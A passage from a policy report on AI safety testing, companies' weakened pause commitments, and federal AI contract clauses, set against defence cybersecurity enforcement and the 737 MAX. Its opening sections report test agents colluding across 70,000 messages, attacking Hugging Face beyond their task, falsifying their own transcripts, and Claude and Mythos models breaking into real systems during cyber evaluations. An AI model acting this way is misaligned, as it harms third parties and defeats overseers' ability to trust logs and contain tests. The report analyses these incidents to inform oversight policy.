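METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, and less to steal the answers. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway.

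Agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own work. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This makes it harder to enforce testing by reading the logs afterwards. Paragraph (c) of the hypothetical contract clause required full logs of Model M's attempts, but it included no requirement to keep Model M from altering them.

Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal OpenAI team noticed by 26 May that models under test had reached the open internet. The attack began more than six weeks later. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It first treated the episode mainly as a security failure, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, as it explained in *The Hugging Face incident and other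 third-party impact from misaligned models*.

OpenAI did invite outside researchers while its own investigation was still under way. Two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at its offices. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models. OpenAI twice asked them back to fill gaps they had identified. It kept the right to redact non-public information and left its handling of the earlier warnings out of the scope of their work.

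METR also acknowledged that it relies on good relations with companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next accident. It said this concern had affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing, although it stood by its conclusions. A government inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about losing access.

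Like OpenAI, Anthropic lost control of some of its tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. One outside partner had built all four evaluations. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

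The government did no better than the companies. AISI deliberately left internet access on during its cyber tests, as was its standard practice at the time, and the agents took unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. AISI has since changed the practice. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic has temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access and now monitors some of the others in real time.

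All three testers had a sound reason to switch off the safeguards, but they underestimated what the models would do without them. A law or contract that requires more testing of this kind should therefore also specify how the tester must contain the model, or it could cause more accidents like these.

### What companies published, and when

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

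The Seoul commitments give OpenAI's explanation some support, because they apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and OpenAI had stronger models at the time. Google's explanation is weaker, because the public was already using a model that Google described as its most intelligent. In both cases the company decided for itself whether its promise applied, and nobody could overrule it.

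Anthropic has sometimes published more than it needed to. The August 2026 risk report that METR reviewed describes several embarrassing episodes, and Mowshowitz discusses each of them in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In one, Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. In another, agents with access to sensitive resources ran with no monitoring or restrictions. Outsiders would have struggled to discover either episode.

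The company was at first less forthcoming about its own escaped tests. It told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that position, according to Nathan Calvin's list of complaints in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in October 2026. He wrote that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. This is one person's general judgement, and it doesn't identify a false statement in any report. But he knew better than almost anyone what went into those reports, and publishing them had not convinced him that the company was careful. He also doubted that new rules would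 be enough without a change of culture, and that doubt applies to contract clauses and statutes as much as to voluntary promises.

### Whether companies acted on the results

Companies have retreated furthest on the duty to act. Anthropic's first safety policy, in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would need. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026.

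Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation as reasons for narrowing its safety pledge, according to Firstpost. It also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

That argument is hard to dismiss, because the same competition made Model M's developer and its rival both skip a test. But competition was already intense in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would set the company back, and a company that drops the promise as that point nears has shown that outsiders can't rely on it. Anthropic's reasoning also supports a binding law more than it supports leaving the matter to companies.

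Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) weakened the company's commitments to act but strengthened its commitments to report, providing for regular risk reports and outside review of them. It also has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, after issuing four in the previous two and a half years. Frequent revision can keep a policy up to date with fast-moving technology, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to hold the company to a particular version.

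Three other companies have moved the same way. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. They also found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier framework, and that Meta had backed away from its own. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

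All four companies had agreed in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. It is arguable whether they have broken that agreement. The agreement allows a company to change its approach if it explains why, and Anthropic did explain. But if that clause covers dropping the promise to stop, any company could get out of the Seoul commitment by giving an explanation.

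By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both said they endorsed the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support one, but none of the companies offered to pause first. The institute noted that every such call for a pause depended on many companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that each could verify.

Companies have sometimes acted better than their policies. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and web browser, as a duty to act on a result would require. Dario Amodei listed the delay among the company's costly choices when he answered Calvin's criticisms. Mowshowitz agreed that these choices had cost the company a lot, though he thought circumstances had forced several of them. OpenAI also acted better than its policies when it halted a rollout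 in September.

In each case, though, the company's own leaders made the decision and could have decided the other way. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. It found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

Whether a model has crossed a threshold is also a matter of judgement, as Anthropic's August report showed. METR had much wider access for its review of the report's section on automated research than for its October review, including extensive data that Anthropic has not published. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.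 METR could publish its disagreement, but Anthropic still decided whether the threshold had been crossed and what to do about it.

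## What government AI contracts require, and how much pressure they exert

A government contract could reduce a developer's control over decisions about danger thresholds, but only if it requires testing and the developer has enough to lose by breaking it. Federal agencies have written many new terms for AI purchases since December 2025, but few concern safety testing.

### The Pentagon's agreements

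In summer 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototype AI tools for the armed forces. The terms were not public until a news organisation sued for them. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted.

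All four companies agreed to give the department access to their best models, brief it on how those models perform, and join tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. In return, the department could share military test data and brief the companies on its missions and the threats it faces.

The term closest to safety testing calls for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict what dangers their future models might pose. The purpose stated in the contracts is to help the department avoid being surprised by new technology. Companies can make these forecasts without testing their models. For example, a developer that has never had its current model try to break into a company network could still correctly predict that next year's models will be able to. The Intercept describes no required test for dangerous abilities, no threshold, and no consequence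 for a bad result.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told the news organisation that AI companies' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and tended to stress risks that suit the companies. She said it was a conflict of interest to let companies report on the risks of their own products. The department can't check even an honest forecast against an independent result. Evidence in Anthropic's lawsuit showed that the department tests new models before using them, but those tests may cover only its own needs.

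The redacted text could contain stricter duties. Later amendments added items for the companies to deliver, but the government blacked out their descriptions. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, which covers classified networks, has a fully redacted section called "System Oversight". The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reported that the department signed such agreements with seven companies on 1 May.

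OpenAI has published some of its contract terms. The limit it quotes in *Our agreement with the Department of War* prohibits the deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans. This limit restricts what the department may do with the model but does not set any testing requirements for OpenAI.

Two of the released documents suggest that the department asked OpenAI to minimize its models' refusals of military requests. OpenAI and the department said that these were drafts released by mistake, and that the final contract has no such term. If so, they show only what the department wanted at one stage of the talks. Another agency publicly made a similar demand.

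### The General Services Administration clause

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft clause for AI purchases, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have allowed agencies to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have prohibited the system from refusing a request on the basis of the contractor's or developer's discretionary policies.

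GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. So a developer could have kept the refusals it had trained into Model M, but it might have had to switch off a separate filter that enforced the developer's rules. Many safeguards against misuse are such filters.

The same draft gave the government useful rights to test. Agencies could run automated assessments at any time, using their own benchmarks, and safety was one of the listed subjects. The contractor had to provide the tools for running these assessments and make a reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days to evaluate a major new version before it withdrew the old one. If a change weakened a model's safeguards, the contractor had seven days to report it and explain how it had evaluated the change, so a company that had done no evaluation would have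 had to disclose that.

Industry objected strongly to the draft, and GSA published a revision in June. The revision dropped the broad licence and the ban on foreign components, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It kept the rule against refusals, according to Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026). Neither FedScoop nor Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) mentions that rule when describing the final version, so GSA may have dropped it too.

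GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. It remains a temporary departure from the agency's regulations until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

| Subject | March draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Any contract for AI capabilities | Purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and receives or produces government data |
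| Testing by the government | Automated assessments, including for safety | Automated assessments, including for safety |
| Weakened safeguards | Contractor reports them within seven days | Contractor reports them within seven days if the change is material |
| Suspension of use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Accuracy | Contractor makes "commercial efforts" to follow principles of truthfulness and political neutrality | Contractor makes "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
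| Foreign AI | Prohibited | Contractor uses American systems as far as possible and discloses changes made for foreign governments |

The final clause, now titled *Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems*, mainly protects government data. *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, from MeriTalk, reports that contractors must keep the data separate from other customers' data, delete it when the contract ends, and not train models on it without permission. None of the duties that MeriTalk, FedScoop and Legal 500 describe would require a contractor to test a model for dangerous abilities.

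The duty to report incidents reflects the same priority. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that an incident must be one that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. If Model M broke into another company's network while searching an agency's case files, but left the files alone, the contractor might not have to report the break-in under this part of the clause.

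The government's right to run its own assessments is more promising. An agency could check whether a model's safeguards resist a fixed set of attacks, and stop using the model if they don't. But the assessments are automated, so they could not replace the weeks of expert attacks AISI used to find flaws in OpenAI's safeguards. The March draft also let the government test only the system as configured for government users, and the published accounts of the final clause mention no right to a version with the safeguards off.

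A right to test also has no effect unless an agency uses it. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to help GSA choose benchmarks, interpret the results and test models on real federal work. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reported that the agencies also planned checklists for others to adopt. GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about its methods or whether it would publish the assessments.

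Some critics worry that the government might test for more than safety. The clause lists "unsolicited ideological content" among the subjects of testing, and contractors must still provide their methods of testing for political bias on request. In *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said that agencies could use such a vague phrase to reject a company over content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology partly shared this concern but thought the shorter final version left less room for political abuse. A published safety standard would leave even less, because an agency would have to say which part of the standard the model had failed.

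### Political neutrality as a condition of payment

The language on bias comes from a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI", which the White House budget office (OMB) turned into purchasing guidance in December. That guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires every new federal solicitation for a large language model to include terms that the model must be truthful and politically neutral.

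Agencies must ask the supplier for its acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, guidance for users and a way for users to send feedback. They may also ask for more, including information about evaluations of the model, according to ExecutiveGov. An agency could therefore request the results of safety tests, but the guidance doesn't require agencies to request them or suppliers to have run any tests.

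Under the guidance, agencies should specify which required terms are "material to eligibility and payment", and should be able to end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Calling terms material would help the government bring a case under the False Claims Act.

The Energy Department adopted the guidance as mandatory purchasing policy on 8 May 2026, in *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). The letter also covers the National Nuclear Security Administration, whose experts helped Anthropic detect dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. A supplier to that agency could therefore face a claim for misrepresenting its chatbot's political neutrality, but the two principles don't cover whether the chatbot could help somebody build a weapon.

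This is still useful evidence for supporters of contract conditions. The administration took about ten months to turn a presidential order into a condition of payment at the Energy Department. A president who wanted safety testing could use the same method.

However, that president would need a better way to check compliance. Lawfare criticised the budget office for letting suppliers evaluate their own performance, which is the weakness of self-attestation. It also complained that existing contracts got a "free pass", but this overstates the problem, because under the guidance agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, and do so before exercising an option to extend them. The guidance expires on 11 December 2027.

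### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Military and intelligence agencies have separate instructions, which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the agencies themselves to do the testing. It gave defence and intelligence officials until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security, and called for plans for an AI test range.

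These tests should show whether a system is secure, works reliably and stays under its operators' control, so they could detect an agent that acts without instructions. The memorandum doesn't direct agencies to test whether the commercial version of the same model could help a criminal make a weapon.

Agencies must ensure, through contract terms or other means, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also drop companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year, for example to test a model from a company it would otherwise have to drop.

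The rule on changes could make it harder for a developer to act on a test result. Suppose Model M's developer finds a new way around the model's safeguards six months after delivery. The developer can fix the problem for its commercial customers that night, but if the fix counts as a material change, a defence agency has to approve it before its own copy is updated. The agency has good reason to want this control, because an officer needs to know that a system won't change during an operation, and it may approve the fix within hours. But if the developer concluded that Model M was too dangerous to use at all, it could only advise the agency to stop using it.

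Lawyers expect these policies to become contract terms. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the instruction to end contracts as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. But the memorandum also calls for reliable and controllable AI, so an agency could arguably drop a supplier whose systems repeatedly failed to meet those criteria. The memorandum does not make payment depend on a developer's own safety testing.

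### What the contracts are worth

Even a strict testing clause needs a penalty that the company would notice. The Pentagon's two-year agreement with OpenAI has a $200 million ceiling, so it would bring in at most $100 million a year on average. That is 0.2% of $50 billion, roughly OpenAI's annual revenue in late 2026.

A ceiling is also only the most the government might pay. The department committed $1.9 million when it signed OpenAI's agreement, according to GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. The contract database HigherGov lists the agreement's potential value as $1,999,999, one dollar more than before the department extended it to June 2027. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 20 minutes. The database may leave out classified work, though, so the real total could be much higher.

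Civilian agencies have paid even less. A GSA official said in 2025 that agencies could license a leading model for "$1 or less", and 43 had signed up by December, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). GSA's final clause makes a contractor pay some of the cost of removing its AI after a termination for cause, but FedScoop reported that GSA capped this liability at 25% of the order, which would be 25 cents on a one-dollar order.

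Companies that sell at these prices presumably expect something more valuable later, such as paid contracts or customers who trust a product because the government uses it. Threatening those future sales could put far more pressure on a developer than ending its current contract. When the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned its products, the company forecast losses many times the value of its Pentagon agreement. But that was an attempt to exclude Anthropic from a whole market, whereas an agency enforcing an ordinary testing clause normally threatens only its own contract.

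The eligibility rule that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed would put all of a company's federal contracts at risk, so it would have more force than a clause in one agreement. Losing federal contracts would also hurt a small supplier more. For a software company with $500 million in revenue, a $200 million contract equals 40% of annual revenue. That company is likely to take the testing clause very seriously, but it may only resell a model that someone else trained.

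### The chance of being caught

The earlier calculation shows how large a penalty has to be. Model M's developer saved $30 million by skipping a thorough test, even after it counted its own share of the possible harm. Suppose it now has a contract worth $200 million to it, and that it will lose the contract if the agency discovers that it skipped the test. Let *q* be the chance of being caught, *L* the loss if caught, and *G* the gain from skipping. The developer tests only if

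*q × L > G*

With these figures, *q* must exceed 30/200, or 15%. At a 10% chance of being caught, the expected loss is $20 million, so the developer still gains a net $10 million by skipping the test.

The relevant loss is the profit the company would give up, which may be much smaller than the contract's ceiling. If the company keeps 20 cents of every dollar as profit, losing a $200 million contract costs it $40 million.

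| What the developer would lose | Chance of being caught that makes testing worthwhile |
|---|---|
| $2 million, about the recorded value of OpenAI's agreement | None, since even certain detection would cost less than the test |
| $40 million, the profit on a $200 million contract at a 20% margin | More than 75% |
| $100 million | More than 30% |
| $200 million | More than 15% |
| $2 billion, from losing a much larger market | More than 1.5% |

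The agency also has to carry out its threat to end the contract. If it does so in only half of the cases it discovers, the 15% threshold doubles to 30%. An agency whose staff rely on Model M every day may well be this lenient. A false certification would lower the threshold, because triple damages under the False Claims Act would add to the company's loss.

Inspection can matter as much as the size of the contract because a developer deciding whether to skip a test weighs the chance of being caught as well as the loss that would follow. Doubling either has the same effect. If the agency now catches one skipped test in ten, it could give the developer a reason to test by raising the contract's value above $300 million, or by hiring enough inspectors to catch one in five. Ten more inspectors at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, and the agency would not have to buy more AI than it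 needed.

Current contract terms do little to raise the chance that an agency will learn of inadequate safety testing. Under GSA's clause, a contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours of gaining "actual knowledge" of it, so a contractor that never asks its supplier about a test may have nothing to report. The March draft would have given the government ownership of the logs from its use of a system, but the final version excludes logs and metadata from the data the government owns. Contractors must still provide a record of the steps an AI agent takes, which would help an agency investigate an accident but would not show how the developer tested the model before delivery.

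A poor test is harder to detect than a missing one, because an inspector can count test attempts more easily than judge the effort put into them. *q* could therefore be very low for poor tests, even with inspectors on site. The government would then need either a much larger penalty or inspectors skilled enough to repeat part of the test themselves.

### Which developers the contracts reach

A testing clause also has to bind the company that can run the test. In 2025 even the leading developers reached agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services while they waited for their own security approvals, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explained in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the flow-down terms in GSA's June draft applied to developers,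 operators, integrators and service providers, including companies with no direct government contract.

The final clause covers only subcontractors that handle government data. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia argued for this narrower rule, writing that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model’s authorship." The rule makes sense for protecting data, since a company that never receives an agency's files can't leak them. But it doesn't work for safety testing, because the company that trained the model knows most about it and controls the versions that evaluators need. If an integrator runs a developer's model on its own servers, the developer may never see the agency's data and may have no duties under the clause.

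Legal 500 warned contractors that the integrator remains responsible even when it doesn't control the model. The integrator can write a testing duty into its agreement with the developer only if the developer accepts it, and an integrator that buys a small share of a large developer's output has little power to insist. The budget office acknowledged this problem in its guidance on bias, noting that what an agency can learn from a reseller depends on the original developer's willingness to cooperate.

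Contract terms don't apply to developers with no federal sales, and the government loses this leverage over other developers when it chooses not to buy from them. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its systems, which made it harder to use a purchase contract to require tests from one of the leading frontier developers.

If a model's weights are downloadable, a contractor can build a product on it without the developer knowing. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, told GSA that flow-down duties for developers of these models were unworkable. An agency can still require the contractor to test the model, and having the weights makes testing easier because the contractor can remove the safeguards without asking permission. But the contract can control only what the agency uses. If the test reveals a dangerous ability, neither the contractor nor the developer can take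 back the copies that other people have downloaded.

Under the clause, contractors don't have to pass on the terms about foreign control for a model whose developer publishes its architecture, weights, code and training data, but they do if the developer publishes only the weights. This distinction concerns foreign influence rather than how dangerous a model is. Publishing the training data may help outsiders study a model, but it doesn't make the model less able to help an attacker.

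For the same reasons, federal contracts mostly can't influence foreign developers. GSA's preference for American systems may keep federal agencies from using a Chinese model, but it gives the model's developer no reason to test.

State governments could somewhat extend the reach of contract conditions. State and local agencies can buy AI through the same GSA schedule as federal agencies, and the March draft defined "Government" as any body entitled to use GSA's purchasing services. States can also set conditions for their own purchases. If California refused to buy any frontier model that had not passed an independent test, a developer that wanted the state's business would have to comply even if federal requirements were weaker. Such a rule might be easier to defend in court than a state law covering every developer.

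The same limits would apply to a state. California would have to offer enough business that losing it would matter to developers, and it would need inspectors who could tell whether a test had taken place. Federal purchasing terms could also discourage developers from adapting a model to a state's rules. GSA's March draft required contractors to disclose whether they had changed a system to comply with any "non-U.S. federal government" framework, which could be read to include California's rules. In the final clause, GSA asks only about changes made for foreign governments.

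## How contractual safety duties have been enforced in other industries

Whether a company honours a testing clause depends heavily on how likely the agency is to catch it breaking the terms. There is no public record of an agency enforcing a clause on frontier-model testing, so the best evidence comes from industries where similar duties have existed for years. The Pentagon required contractors to meet a cybersecurity standard and mostly trusted them to check their own compliance. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX. When NASA bought flights to the space station, its own engineers took part in the reviews.

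### Defence contractors that assessed themselves

Many defence contractors hold unclassified information that could still help an enemy, such as engineering drawings of a weapon. Since 2017 they have had to protect it by following a NIST standard, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026). The standard has 110 requirements, and a contract clause makes it binding. But the Pentagon generally relied on bidders' own statements that they complied, as it acknowledged in the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024).

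These requirements are much easier to check than the quality of an AI test. An auditor can see within minutes whether employees need more than a password to log in. Many companies still didn't comply. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) covered ten contractors. Nine were left from a sample of 26, drawn from the 12,075 contractors with defence contracts worth at least $1 million, after the auditors dropped 17 for reasons such as an expired contract. The tenth came from an earlier audit. The auditors examined one of the ten only for a security incident and found weaknesses at the other nine. Seven did not enforce multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password, and six were slow to fix known flaws in their networks.

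One company's contract had always required multifactor authentication, but the company's system administrator told the auditors that it was a financial hardship for small businesses and that he believed it was not standard among them.

The auditors also found that government contracting offices had no process for verifying a company's security before awarding a contract, and did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information. In one case, classified information stayed unprotected in a commercial cloud for almost two years because neither the contractor nor the Defense Threat Reduction Agency acted promptly.

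A sample of ten contractors not chosen at random can't establish a failure rate for the whole industry, but later checks gave similar results. CSIS reported that a 2022 audit found violations of the standard at all ten research contractors it covered. The director of the Pentagon's own assessment centre told README (*Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*) that three quarters of the 220 contractors it examined over about three years had failed to implement baseline controls.

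The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) reviewed five audits covering 29 contractors. In all five, contracting officials had no process for verifying that contractors met cybersecurity requirements. Officials were slow to correct this, and 24 recommendations about their oversight were still open in October 2023, some for as long as four years.

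### What a false score cost

In late 2020 the Pentagon began requiring contractors to submit a score showing how much of the cybersecurity standard they had implemented, on a scale from −203 to 110. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor for the Army and Air Force, reported 104. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It admitted these facts and paid $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

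LOGZONE, a Navy contractor, gave itself a perfect cybersecurity score of 110 in October 2021, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). Government assessors scored it at −170 in 2024. The company settled the False Claims Act allegations for $507,144 in June 2026 without admitting liability.

Other defence contractors have settled over similar failures. Aero Turbine and its private equity owner paid $1.75 million and received credit for cooperating (Justice Department, *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*). A group of contractors paid $8.4 million in 2025 (A&O Shearman, *Defense Contractors To Pay $8.4 Million To Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, 2025). In November 2026, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million, although the government had not alleged any particular cyberattack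 or data breach (Legal 500, *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors*, 2026). The ILC settlement is encouraging for supporters of testing clauses because it suggests that the government can penalise a neglected precaution without waiting for a disaster.

These five settlements add up to about $28 million, which is less than Model M's developer saved by skipping one thorough test. A frontier developer with a large contract could owe much more, since damages depend on the government's loss. But the penalty may still be too small to deter cheating, given the chance of being caught. Half of LOGZONE's payment was restitution, so the total was about double the restitution. Suppose a company saves $1 million by ignoring the standard and would have to pay twice that if caught. It gains on average by cheating unless the chance of being caught is above 50%. With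 triple damages, the chance would have to be above a third.

The chance of an official inspection was far lower than that. README reported that about 80,000 contractors held the sensitive information. The centre assessed 220 of them in three years, which is fewer than one in a thousand in a typical year, although it may have concentrated on the most important ones.

Insiders can considerably raise the chance that a false certification is discovered. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, and the whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received $851,000. An engineer who knew that Model M's developer had made three attempts instead of twelve could sue too if a false certification had led an agency to pay. Robert Metzger, a lawyer who has advised the Pentagon on cyber risks to its suppliers, told README that the act was not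 a good tool for enforcing cybersecurity standards because it gives whistleblowers a financial motive. MORSECORP, however, had known its real score for months and left the false one in place.

Enforcement under the act is also slow. LOGZONE settled more than four and a half years after submitting its perfect score. An AI developer might replace its model several times during such a case, so a settlement could punish a false statement about a test long after the test was relevant.

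### Seven years without compulsory outside certification

Because of the 2019 audit, the Pentagon decided that it had to verify contractors' claims. It created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, which kept the NIST standard and added ways of checking compliance. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the programme's three levels. Companies with the least sensitive information assess themselves every year. Many of those with more sensitive information need an assessment by an accredited outside organisation every three years. Government assessors examine contractors on the most critical work.

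Small companies, which make up about three quarters of the defence industry, complained about the cost and complexity of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The Pentagon announced a simpler version in November 2021, completed the main rule in October 2024 and began putting CMMC terms into contracts in November 2025. At first, companies could assess themselves. The Pentagon planned to start requiring outside assessments widely on 10 November 2026 but suspended that phase in July.

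Pentagon officials blamed "paralyzing costs" for driving suppliers away. The Pentagon estimated that an initial outside assessment, including preparation, would cost a small company about $102,000. The Small Business Administration put the total cost of compliance at up to $594,000. The larger figure includes the cost of meeting the standard itself, which these contractors should have been doing since 2017. CSIS pointed out that some critics confuse the two costs. A company that says an audit is too expensive because it would first have to secure its network gives reason to doubt its earlier assurances.

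Assessors were also scarce. By late 2025 there were 92 approved organisations with 633 certified assessors. Schoemaker reported that the revised programme would require audits of about 78,000 suppliers. To audit them all every three years, the organisations would each have to average more than five audits a week. GAO warned that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage, and that too many waivers could undermine the programme's purpose.

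The quality of the assessors was also in doubt. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third Party Organizations* (2025) found that the Pentagon had not effectively carried out its process for authorising them. ExecutiveGov reported that two of the 11 organisations whose files the auditors reviewed had been authorised without a signed agreement and code of conduct.

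In a memo on 3 September 2026, the Pentagon told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from their requirements but keep self-assessment. The pause was still in effect when the House held a hearing on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. By then, a Pentagon task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported. More than seven years after the audit that prompted the programme, the Pentagon still does not generally require outside certification.

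The cost objection would be weaker for a frontier developer. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $594,000 in about six minutes. But a small integrator might have to pay for tests of another company's model, and main contractors may impose testing requirements on more companies than necessary. Under CMMC, many main contractors demanded the stricter certification from subcontractors that did not need sensitive information for their current work, in case they needed it later. An AI testing clause would have to specify which company must run each test, or several companies might pay to repeat the same one.

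### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to approve the Boeing 737 MAX before airlines could fly it, failed to check the aircraft properly. This was a failure of regulation, not of a purchase contract, but it still matters for AI because the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, who approved parts of the design on its behalf.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

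Boeing had evidence of the danger by 2012. In a simulator session that year, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, according to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 final report on the 737 MAX. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing employees authorized to act on the FAA's behalf knew about the session but did not tell the agency.

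Boeing later gave MCAS much more power to move the aircraft's tail. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about this change but key certification engineers did not. A year earlier, an international panel of aviation regulators had concluded that the FAA was not involved enough to judge for itself whether Boeing's proposed work on MCAS was adequate.

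The employees who checked the aircraft for the FAA depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey cited by the House committee, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure. An AI company's internal testers would be in a similar position if the government accepted their approval in place of its own.

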